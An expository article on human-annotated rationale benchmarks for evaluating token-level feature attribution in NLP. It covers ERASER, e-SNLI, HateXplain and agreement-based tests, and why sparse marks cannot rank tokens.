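# Human-annotated benchmarks for feature attribution in NLP, and why sparse annotations rarely give a token ranking

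## What attribution methods produce and what annotators mark

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. In natural language processing (NLP), the input is a text, and the explanation usually appears as a heatmap in which stronger colour on a word means that the word contributed more. Many procedures produce such heatmaps, and they often disagree about the same output of the same model. Researchers therefore want an outside standard, and a popular one is a set of texts in which people have marked the words that justify the right answer. The closer a heatmap comes to these marks, the better it scores on the benchmark. The comparison is not straightforward, because a heatmap has a number for every word, while a human annotation usually marks only a few words and leaves the rest blank.

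### Tokens, scores and rankings

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, either a word or a piece of one; rare words often become two or three tokens. An attribution method, also called a saliency method, is a procedure that gives each input token a score for its contribution to one model output. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, write it as a function

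$$E_f(f(\mathbf{x})): \Sigma^n \to \mathbb{R}^n$$

where $f$ is the model, $\mathbf{x}$ is a text of $n$ tokens and $\Sigma$ is the set of possible tokens. So $n$ tokens go in and $n$ numbers come out. The numbers belong to one output only. A classifier's score for "positive" and its score for "negative" each have their own attribution, and so does every word that a text generator might produce next.

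Suppose a model labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. If each word counts as one token, an attribution method scores nine tokens for that label. Separately, a person looks for the words that support the label and marks "acting" and "superb".

| Token, in reading order | Score | Rank | Person's annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The (first) | 0.015 | 8 | blank |
| plot | 0.07 | 5 | blank |
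| is (first) | 0.005 | 9 | blank |
| thin | 0.11 | 4 | blank |
| but | 0.18 | 2 | blank |
| the (second) | 0.03 | 7 | blank |
| acting | 0.15 | 3 | marked |
| is (second) | 0.04 | 6 | blank |
| superb | 0.40 | 1 | marked |

Sorting the tokens from highest to lowest score gives a full ranking, which orders every token without ties. Benchmarks often use this ranking instead of the raw scores because different methods may use different scales.

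The scores in the table are all positive and add up to 1, but real scores need not meet either condition. Many methods return signed values and would probably give "thin" a negative score, because the word is evidence for the other label. Whoever ranks the tokens must then decide whether high importance means a high signed value, which puts "thin" at the bottom, or a large absolute value, which can put it near the top. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) faced the same choice with images in *SmoothGrad* and found that the better option depended on the dataset.

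### How the methods arrive at their scores

The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed by a tiny amount. A model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so the gradient has one value for each number, and these values must be combined into a single score for the token. One option is to take the length of the gradient vector. Another is to multiply each gradient value by the matching embedding value and add up the products. Ding and Koehn (2021) chose the second option in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* after the vector length did much worse in their preliminary experiments.

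Gradients are noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found that they can change sharply between two images that a human cannot tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds a little random noise to each of many copies of the input and averages the resulting gradients. Ding and Koehn used thirty noisy copies when they applied it to language models.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of an output that rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1: at $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although going from 0 to 2 moved the output from 0 to 1. Their Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (for text, embeddings of all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

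$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so $x$ receives a score of $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the entire change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME. It removes random subsets of words, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original text. Each word's coefficient is its score. The original version of LIME caps the number of words with a non-zero coefficient, so all other words tie at zero in the ranking. It also ignores word position,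 so both occurrences of "is" in the review would share one score.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each token using the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with the model's expected output when no tokens are known, adds the tokens one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A token's score is its average change over every possible order. The scores sum to the model's output minus the starting value. Nine tokens have 362,880 possible orders, so practical versions estimate the average.

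Attention weights look like an attribution, though the model produces them without a separate attribution method. An attention layer assigns the tokens weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average its internal representations of the text. Researchers have often displayed these weights as a heatmap. For a negative film review whose heatmap highlighted "waste", Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found a very different set of weights that gave effectively the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains anything depends on the definition of explanation.

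These procedures disagree with one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from one version of the gradient, the lowest from LIME and a middling one from Integrated Gradients, all for the same prediction by the same model. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order.

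Attribution methods disagree partly because they define attribution differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, because the first is always smaller along the straight path between those points. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed, and gives each input half, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second change is made. Both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so anyone choosing between two heatmaps needs something to check them against.

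### Why human rationales became the reference

A rationale is the words or sentences a person marked as supporting a label. Some authors say "highlight" instead because they think "rationale" suggests human-like intent when the explanation comes from a model.

Rationales were first used to train classifiers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) traces their use in text classification to Zaidan and colleagues (2007), who penalised a classifier during training when its parameters disagreed with what people had marked. They hoped to get more out of each hour of annotation, not to explain models. By the time *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations, such data was also used to train models that explain themselves and to evaluate explanations.

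Human annotations came to be used for evaluation largely because there were few alternatives. Nobody can determine the true importance of each word by inspecting a large network. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for their images, so they judged the heatmaps by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues found that when a heatmap looked wrong, no empirical test they could think of would show whether the error came from the model or the attribution method.

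Human marks at least exist independently of any attribution method. Ding and Koehn note a precedent in computer vision, where early studies compared saliency maps with boxes people drew around the main object in a picture. ERASER then put seven text datasets into one format with shared measures of agreement. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still lists those measures, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) applies them to hate speech detection.

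### Plausibility and faithfulness

Agreement with a rationale is evidence about an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it agrees with human judgement. It is easy to mistake this for evidence about faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many authors conflated the two.

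Film reviews show how a heatmap can match a person's marks but be wrong about the model. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) and Ross and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Bastings and colleagues, showed that sentiment classifiers learn to largely ignore a review's prose when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Suppose that the invented review ended with "9 / 10" and that such a classifier called it positive. A heatmap that highlighted "acting" and "superb" would match the person's marks exactly, even though the model took its answer from the digits. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation attached to it.

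A classifier can also rely on words that no annotator would mark. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word was a strong predictor of that class in the training data. This explanation would have scored poorly against human rationales, even though it gave the researchers a reason not to trust the classifier.

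DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human annotations measures plausibility and does not establish what the model relied on. Faithfulness needs separate tests, such as deleting the highlighted words and checking how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these tests should not involve human judgement at all.

### Marked, rejected and unjudged tokens

Even as a measure of plausibility, the comparison is difficult because a method scores every token, while a person marks only a few. The invented review has nine scores but only two marked words, and the film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens each. The person also did not rank the two marked words, so the annotation cannot be used to check whether "superb" should score above "acting", as the method has it.

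The blanks cause more trouble than the marks, because a blank can mean either of two things. Marked tokens are those a person called important. Rejected tokens are those a person considered and called unimportant. Unjudged tokens are those nobody assessed. Imagine that the person paused at "thin", decided that a complaint about the plot does nothing for a positive label, and moved on. That makes "thin" a rejected token. The same person went straight to "acting" and "superb" and never gave "but" a thought, so "but" is unjudged. Many datasets nevertheless store an annotation as one digit per token, and the review becomes

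0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1

with the same zero for "thin" and for "but". Once the annotation is in this form, nobody can recover which zeros record a decision.

Even careful annotators leave tokens unjudged. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, typical instructions encourage people to mark a short piece of evidence that is enough to justify the label, rather than all of the evidence. In their example, "great" appears more than once in a text. Marking one occurrence is enough to justify the label, but the model may rightly use another that the annotator left unmarked.

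The verdict on the method depends partly on what a zero means. In the invented review, the method ranked "but" second, above "acting", which the annotator had marked. If the annotator considered "but" and rejected it, this ranking fairly counts against the method's plausibility. If the annotator never considered "but", the ranking contradicts no human judgement. The annotator might well have marked the word if asked, because it is where the review turns from complaint to praise.

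## Choosing annotations: datasets, instructions and blank tokens

The meaning of a blank token depends on what the annotators read, what instruction they followed, how many of them worked on each text, and what researchers later did with their answers. These all vary, even between datasets that share a benchmark and a file format.

### The seven datasets in ERASER

ERASER is the usual place to start. DeYoung and colleagues collected extra annotations for three of its seven datasets. In the table below, the unit of marking follows *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which reviews these datasets and introduces its own. A snippet is a stretch of text of any length. "Exhaustive" means that annotators marked all the supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

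| Dataset and task | Examples (train / validation / test) | Average tokens | Unit marked | Exhaustive marks | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: did a medical trial find that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome? | 7,958 / 972 / 959 | 4,761 | snippet | some validation and test articles | not measured |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 6,363 / 1,491 / 2,817 | 3,583 | snippet | 199 test documents | 0.618 |
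| Movie Reviews: positive or negative? | 1,600 / 200 / 200 | 774 | snippet | whole test set | 0.712 |
| FEVER: does a source support or refute a claim? | 97,957 / 6,122 / 6,111 | 327 | sentence | more or less, by default | 0.854 |
| MultiRC: is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 24,029 / 3,214 / 4,848 | 303 | sentence | more or less, by default | 0.728 |
| CoS-E: multiple-choice questions on common sense | 8,733 / 1,092 / 1,092 | 28 | snippet | more or less, by default | 0.619 |
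| e-SNLI: how does one sentence bear on another? | 549,309 / 9,823 / 9,807 | 16 | word | more or less, by default | 0.743 |

The size of the unit annotators mark limits how finely the data can compare tokens. FEVER annotators mark whole sentences, so "the" and "of" count as evidence along with the decisive name. BoolQ's original annotations mark passages averaging 110 tokens, while the marked stretches in e-SNLI average under two. When a whole passage is marked, an attribution method gets no credit for ranking the decisive word above the articles around it, and can lose credit for ranking one of those articles below an unmarked content word elsewhere in the document.

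Annotations may also be tied to something other than the label. In MultiRC, each question has several candidate answers, and DeYoung and colleagues turned each candidate into a separate true-or-false example. The marked sentences belong to the question, so its right and wrong answers share one rationale, even though an attribution explains the model's output for only one answer.

The agreement figures need some care too. Most tokens in most texts are blank, so two annotators will agree on most tokens whatever they do. Kappa corrects for this:

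$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how much each of them marks. Take the nine-token review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". One person marked "acting" and "superb"; suppose a second marks "but" and "superb". They agree on seven of nine tokens, or 78%. Chance alone would give $(2/9)^2 + (7/9)^2 = 53/81$, or 65%, so kappa is only 0.36. Kappa still counts every token that both people left blank as an agreement. If neither of them considered the token, they agreed about nothing.

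DeYoung and colleagues also computed kappa differently across datasets. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which raises kappa because the vote includes that annotator's own marks. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the team marked a sample and compared the result with the existing rationales. FEVER has the highest kappa in the table, but it comes from 24 documents, compared with 9,807 for e-SNLI.

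### Enough evidence and all the evidence

A rationale is sufficient if a reader could give the label from it alone. A sufficient rationale can still leave much of the evidence unmarked, as with the repeated "great".

ERASER's statistics give a rough idea of how much evidence the original annotations miss. In the Evidence Inference validation set, the original marks cover 1.38% of the text, with about 1.3 snippets per question. Where annotators marked exhaustively, the marks cover 4.47%, with about five snippets per question. In Movie Reviews, the share rises from 7.45% to 19.10%. These comparisons are rough because the two kinds of marks come from different documents. In Movie Reviews, the number of snippets per review rose by about half, but their average length also nearly doubled, from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens, so some of the extra tokens may be words around the same evidence. Even so, a method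 that highlights an unmarked passage in the original data may well have found evidence for the label.

Collecting exhaustive marks took time and money. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all 200 test reviews, at about five minutes each, after comparing every applicant's annotations of six documents with their own. For Evidence Inference, they hired four medical professionals. Each article took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average. Only one person annotated each of the 125 articles, so the table has no kappa for them. Three crowdworkers annotated each BoolQ document, taking 21 minutes on average for $1.50, a pay rate DeYoung and colleagues call unintended.

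They considered the marks in the other four datasets exhaustive "by default" and collected no more. Wang and colleagues disagree about e-SNLI, rating its highlights as neither exhaustive nor sufficient. They have good reason to, given the instructions that e-SNLI's annotators followed.

### What e-SNLI's annotators could mark

Each e-SNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise may imply the hypothesis (entailment), rule it out (contradiction) or leave it open (neutral). Annotators saw the relation, highlighted the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote a one-sentence explanation using those words. The highlights are therefore a side product of the written explanations, as *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) points out. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation or test pair has three.

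Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), lists the rules for highlighting. For entailment, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise and could also highlight words in the hypothesis. For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they had to highlight at least one word in the hypothesis and could not highlight any in the premise. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the neutral rule was meant to emphasise the asymmetry of the relation and stop workers from confusing the two sentences. Annotators also had to focus on the parts of the premise that the hypothesis does not repeat.

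These rules probably helped people write better explanations, but they distort a comparison with token scores. For example, the premise "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man plays guitar for his family" form a neutral pair. An attribution method might well give "stage" a high score, and many readers would accept that, because a stage suggests a wider audience without excluding the family. But annotators weren't allowed to mark premise words in neutral pairs, so those tokens are unjudged, even though the file may contain zeros for them. With contradictions, the rules could produce the opposite error, because annotators had to mark a word in each sentence even if they thought one sentence contained all the evidence.

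*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) avoids the first problem by using only entailment and contradiction pairs. Annotators had highlighted 18% of the words in that data. DeYoung and colleagues give 27.3% for e-SNLI's training set, counting only the sentences they treat as relevant, so the share of marked words depends on how the data is prepared. The original *e-SNLI* paper (2018) suggested using the highlights to test attention models and explanations that select a subset of the input, which is much closer to what the annotators produced than a ranking is.

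### One set of texts, seven instructions

e-SNLI differs from the other datasets in too many ways to isolate the effect of its instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022) isolated that effect in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. They chose 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts, and kept only texts whose label was correct and easy to see. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each text with the right answer and marked the important words. Every text had three annotators under each instruction.

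The first problem was finding reliable workers. The platform publishes each worker's approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. Among workers with rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations contained no marks, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. Above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but Chiang and Lee still found people who marked only the first word of each text, or scattered marks over punctuation and words like "is" and "the". The platform's "Master" qualification did not solve the problem either, so Chiang and Lee ran ten trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand.

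These workers then followed one of seven instructions. Under four vague ones, they marked each "word" or the "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added four worked examples to one of the vague instructions, highlighting either as few words as possible or complete phrases. Under the last, which was precise, workers marked a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. Chiang and Lee scored five attribution methods against each set of marks. The table gives the SST-2 results for the three best methods, with agreement measured by kappa. The middle column counts stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "is".

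| Instruction | Share of words marked | Stop words among the marks | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Words that are critical | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that are critical | 38% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
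| Examples with few words | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Examples with whole phrases | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

People who saw whole-phrase examples marked more than twice as much as people asked to imagine removing words. On SST-2, the removal instruction also produced the best agreement between annotators, while worked examples did not improve agreement. Chiang and Lee found no consistent effect of using "word" or "part" in the instructions, so I would not make much of that difference.

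The instruction also changed which method scored highest. Integrated Gradients scored 0.05 above the plain gradient under the removal instruction, but 0.07 below it when workers had seen whole-phrase examples. SmoothGrad came first under one of the vague instructions. Most of the gaps are too small to trust with 100 sentences and one model, but the change for Integrated Gradients is large by comparison. Part of it may come from the scoring, because Chiang and Lee let each method highlight as many words as the annotators had marked on average, and that number changed with the instruction. Most of these patterns did not hold on CoS-E, where the model answered only 48.5% of the questions correctly, which may have made its attributions harder to match with any annotations.

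Chiang and Lee also checked how well ERASER's annotation process is documented. The three datasets that DeYoung and colleagues annotated themselves have details of the workers and their pay but no full instructions. For the other four, Chiang and Lee found detailed instructions but nothing on workers' qualifications or pay. As a result, users can't reconstruct the whole procedure for any of the seven datasets.

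### Word-level marks for hate speech

Several newer datasets with word-level marks concern hate speech. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain* from 20,148 English posts on Twitter and Gab. Three workers classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose one of the first two, workers highlighted the words that could justify that class. These posts have two or three rationales each, with about 5.5 marked tokens, while the average post in the dataset has 23.4 tokens. The workers who had classified a post were not always available to highlight it, so some workers justified a class that others had chosen.

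Posts labelled "normal" have no rationales. Mathew and colleagues gave every token in these posts equal weight when training models on the rationales. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which covers Hindi, Telugu and English, gives every token of a non-hateful text a zero. Neither convention records a judgement about which words make a post harmless, so these values cannot be used to test an attribution for the "normal" class.

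In *HateBRXplain*, Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto (2025) provide 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments, of which the 3,500 offensive ones have rationales from two annotators. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports annotator agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works for any number of annotators. For the rationales, alpha is 0.49 in HateXplain and 0.62 in HateBRXplain; for the class labels, it is 0.42 and 0.75. Later papers sometimes give 0.46 as the agreement on HateXplain's rationales, but Mathew and colleagues report that number when describing the class labels.

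With agreement this modest, the method of merging annotations matters. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) keeps a token if at least half of the people who supplied a rationale marked it. A token needs two votes in a post with three rationales but only one in a post with two. This "majority" rule is stricter for some HateXplain posts than for others, and the merged file does not show which. Keeping the share of votes for each token avoids the problem.

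Eilertsen and colleagues also identified 335 test posts, roughly a sixth of the test set, whose class labels looked wrong. Without those posts, their model's accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. They found the posts by analysing model predictions, which would favour the model, and they accept that some may be legitimate disagreements. Even so, the rationales annotators gave for doubtful labels are an unreliable reference for evaluating attributions.

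High agreement may partly reflect training. The annotators of *X-MuTeST* reached 61–80% agreement in the first rounds. Agreement rose after they attended guidance sessions and annotated the data again. The final figure measures how consistently trained people apply shared guidelines, and untrained readers might still disagree about the same words as much as before.

One text can also need several rationales. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) introduces a Portuguese dataset in which a comment can have up to three moral labels, such as "fairness" or "betrayal", each with its own marked words. The average rationale length ranges from 5.8 words for "degradation" to 10.8 for "fairness". Merging the marks across labels would lose the link between each rationale and the label it supports.

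### Marks sorted into sets

Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark so that the annotations would be complete but include no unnecessary tokens. It covers sentiment analysis, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and reading comprehension, with about 2,000 examples per task in English and slightly more in Chinese. Language students first marked every token that supports the correct answer. They then sorted these tokens into sets, each of which had to be enough for the answer without any unnecessary tokens. In the invented sentence "The acting is superb and the music is lovely", "acting" and "superb" would form one set, and "music" and "lovely" another. The English sentiment texts have 2.1 sets on average, and the other English tasks have 1.0.

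Senior annotators then rated the rationales. To pass, a rationale needed average scores of 3.6 out of 4 for compactness, 2.6 out of 3 for exhaustiveness and 3.0 out of 3 for sufficiency, so every rater had to give it the top score for sufficiency. Rationales that failed went back to the students, and Wang and colleagues discarded any that still failed after three rounds.

As a further check, Wang and colleagues gave models only the marked tokens. RoBERTa-base, a widely used language model, correctly classified 92.4% of the English sentiment texts this way, against 93.8% with the full text. This supports the claim that the marks are sufficient, although they concede that isolated words are an unnatural input whose effects on a model are hard to control.

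A blank token in this benchmark is better evidence that annotators rejected it than a blank in most of ERASER, because several people checked specifically for missing evidence. The tokens within a set still have no order. The share of tokens marked also varies by task, from 10.4% in English reading comprehension to 50.4% in the question pairs, where even a random ordering would put many marked tokens near the top.

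### Rationales written by language models

Annotation on this scale is expensive, so some researchers have used language models to do it. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to predict token importance from a model's attention weights, which requires word-level annotations. HateXplain includes them, but SST-2 and CoLA (sentences labelled for grammaticality) do not.

Mihaila first asked four language models to mark HateXplain posts, compared their marks with the human ones, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of the other two datasets, SST-2 and CoLA, Mihaila then prepared 30 examples with human marks, tried seven versions of the prompt and kept the best. Claude labelled the training sentences and marked the words that justified each label. Mihaila dropped the sentences Claude mislabelled, which left 5,971 training sentences for SST-2 and 2,426 for CoLA.

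On SST-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the chosen prompt found 77% of the words that people had marked, but people had marked only 58% of the words it chose. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.66 or 0.69 depending on the averaging. For CoLA, Mihaila reports an F1 of 0.88 in the text but 0.81 in a table. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since Mihaila used the same comparison to select the prompt. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might do better, but someone would have to measure that on the dataset in question.

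Mihaila's main text describes two people annotating the test sets independently, but the appendix describes two people verifying Claude's marks on 195 SST-2 and 51 CoLA sentences. Alpha was 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA. If both annotators started from Claude's marks, some of that agreement comes from those marks, because people checking a highlighted sentence may accept a plausible highlight or fail to add a word they would have marked in an unmarked sentence.

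The CoLA training marks also appear to differ from the test marks. Mihaila let each competing attribution method highlight 15 words per CoLA sentence, the average number marked in the training data. Most methods recovered nearly all the words in the test reference, but only about 21% of the words they highlighted were in it. If the 15 does come from Claude's labels, Claude marked far more words per sentence than the test reference contains.

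Marks like these can be useful for training, since a method can learn from imperfect examples and be tested against human marks later. They are a poor basis for claims about plausibility because they are one language model's guess about what people would mark. A researcher who wants to use them more widely could have a second person mark a sample of the same texts from scratch. If the language model agrees with the first person about as well as the second person does, its marks are a reasonable substitute for human marks on similar texts.

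### Questions to put to a dataset

- Which output do the marks support? Annotators usually justify the correct label, so their marks do not apply when the model predicts another one. Mihaila, for instance, evaluated attributions only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.
- Was every token open to marking? If a rule put some tokens off limits, leave them out of the comparison.
- Did annotators have to give a verdict on each token? An instruction to enter 0 or 1 for every word suggests that they did, but if the form started with zeros already filled in, an untouched zero may mean nothing.
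- Did the instruction ask for enough evidence or for all of it? In the first case, the safest reading of a blank is "unjudged".
- How many people marked each text, and are their separate marks available? From a merged file, nobody can tell a unanimous mark from a narrow majority.
- What share of the tokens carries a mark in the exact version to be used? This largely determines how well a random ordering would score, so it is worth computing afresh.
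- Did people make the marks, or did they approve marks that a language model had proposed? If the paper is unclear, ask its author before treating the marks as human judgements.

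## A benchmark built from grammatical agreement

Grammar offers a reference that does not depend on how annotators read an instruction. An English present-tense verb must agree with its subject in number, so a language model that continues "the children with the telescope" with "are" instead of "is" ought to have taken the plural from "children". Linguists have already labelled the nouns, verbs and subjects in large collections of text, and researchers can use these labels to test attribution methods without asking anyone which words are important.

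### The first agreement test

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, avoided human relevance judgements because they are expensive and because people may not attend to the same words as the model. They instead trained small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, to predict whether a verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural from the words before it. When the network was right, an attribution method earned a point if its highest-scored word was the verb's subject. A second, looser score also covered wrong predictions and gave a point if the highest-scored word was any noun with the predicted number. For example, if the network correctly predicts a singular verb after "the link provided by the editor above", a top score on "link" earns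 both points, while a top score on "editor" earns only the second.

For one of the networks, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network), a randomly chosen word was the subject 27% of the time. The word directly before the verb was the subject 66% of the time, so many sentences were easy. The length of the plain gradient identified the subject 63% of the time, slightly less often than that simple rule. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer by each unit's contribution, identified it 86% of the time.

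Words other than the subject can also indicate whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "few if any events in history", followed by "are", the word "few" indicates a plural, although it is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues concluded that the absolute scores should be interpreted with caution but that comparisons between methods still hold. Those comparisons are fair only if the methods are equally likely to pick such clues, which nobody has checked.

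### Cues, attractors and the pass rule

Ding and Koehn extended this test to larger models and to the gender of pronouns. They also stopped requiring the subject to have the highest score of all. Their test works as follows:

1. Take the text up to a verb or pronoun, and sort the nouns in it into two sets. Cues match the correct form in number or gender, and attractors do not.
2. Have the model predict the form: singular or plural for a verb, feminine or masculine for a pronoun.
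3. Compute the attribution scores for that prediction.
4. Compare the highest-scored cue with the highest-scored attractor.

If $C$ is the set of cues, $A$ the set of attractors and $\psi(w)$ the score of word $w$, an attribution for a correct prediction passes when

$$\max_{w \in C} \psi(w) > \max_{w \in A} \psi(w)$$

For an incorrect prediction, the inequality must reverse. If a model follows "the consultant that loves the parents" with a plural verb, "parents" probably misled it, and a good attribution should give that word a higher score than "consultant". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that attractors between a subject and its verb lower language models' accuracy, so this second rule applies to many predictions.

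Together, the two rules require the highest-scored noun to have the number or gender that the model predicted. A program could therefore pass every case without examining the model, by looking up each noun in a dictionary and giving the highest score to one that matches the prediction. So Ding and Koehn treat the test as a measure of plausibility and use other tests for faithfulness.

They also wanted signed scores because of this rule. An attractor is evidence against the correct form, so it should ideally get a large negative score. The length of a gradient vector is never negative, so it cannot represent such evidence.

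### A probe in place of the last layer

A language model normally predicts its next word from a whole vocabulary, and agreement is only one of many factors in the prediction. Suppose it continues "At the polling station people" with "vote". The word "people" explains the plural form, but "polling station" helps explain why the model predicted "vote" rather than a verb such as "sing". An attribution that gave "station" the highest score could explain the word well but fail the test, because the test expects "people" to score highest.

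To avoid this, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with a linear layer that predicts only a label such as "plural". They trained this small added layer, called a probe, and kept the rest of the model fixed. The probe uses the part of the model's internal representation that bears on number or gender, so gradients unrelated to that label don't reach the input.

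The drawback is that the attribution now explains the probe's label, not the word the original model would have produced. The probe may also use information about grammatical number that the original final layer uses differently or barely at all. The results apply to the model with the probe attached, and carry over to ordinary word prediction only to the extent that the probe and the original final layer use the representation in the same way.

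### The four test sets

| Test set | Agreement | Text | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | verb number | natural sentences | 1,448 |
| Syneval | verb number | sentences made from templates | 6,280 |
| CoNLL-2012 | pronoun gender | natural documents | 586 |
| Winobias | pronoun gender | sentences made from templates | 1,000 |

The two template sets have exactly one cue and one attractor per case, while the natural texts often have several of each.

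Ding and Koehn filtered the Penn Treebank, keeping a case only if it had an attractor, the verb did not directly follow its subject, and at least one attractor was no more than ten words ahead of the subject. This removed the easy sentences that had made up much of the earlier test and left 1,448 cases from 49,168 sentences.

The gender labels for CoNLL-2012 are less reliable. The documentation for the original labels is missing, so Ding and Koehn inferred gender from pronouns that refer to the same person, titles such as "Mr." and a tool that guesses gender from names. They checked some of the results by hand and found most correct. Every word of a mention goes into the same set, so all five words of "Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak" count as masculine cues. An attribution method can pass by giving "Israeli" the highest score, though the word has no gender.

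Winobias has sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", which either "she" or "he" could naturally follow, so Ding and Koehn designated the feminine pronoun as the expected one. This choice does not affect the overall pass rates, because the rule always follows the gender the model predicted.

### How much of the ranking one case settles

In the Syneval example "the consultant that loves the parents", which comes before a singular verb, "consultant" is the only cue and "parents" is the only attractor. The six tokens form $6 \times 5 / 2 = 15$ pairs, but the annotation only implies that "consultant" should outrank "parents" when the prediction is correct. The other fourteen pairs have no reference order, so a rank correlation could use only one pair. Of the 720 possible orders of the six tokens, 360 place "consultant" above "parents" and so pass, including many with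 "the" at the top.

The annotation doesn't judge "loves", so an attribution that ranks it highly doesn't contradict the annotation. "Loves" is itself a singular verb with "consultant" as its subject, and a model could reasonably use it to predict another singular verb. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports a related result in a Gemma language model. Changing the internal representation of the subject noun in early layers changed the predicted verb's number, but by the middle layers the word "that" and the verb after it also contained information from the subject.

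With several cues, a pass establishes less than one might expect. In logical notation, the rule for a correct prediction is

$$\exists c \in C \;\; \forall a \in A: \; \psi(c) > \psi(a)$$

which means that some cue outranks every attractor. The stronger requirement, that each cue outranks each attractor, would be

$$\forall c \in C \;\; \forall a \in A: \; \psi(c) > \psi(a)$$

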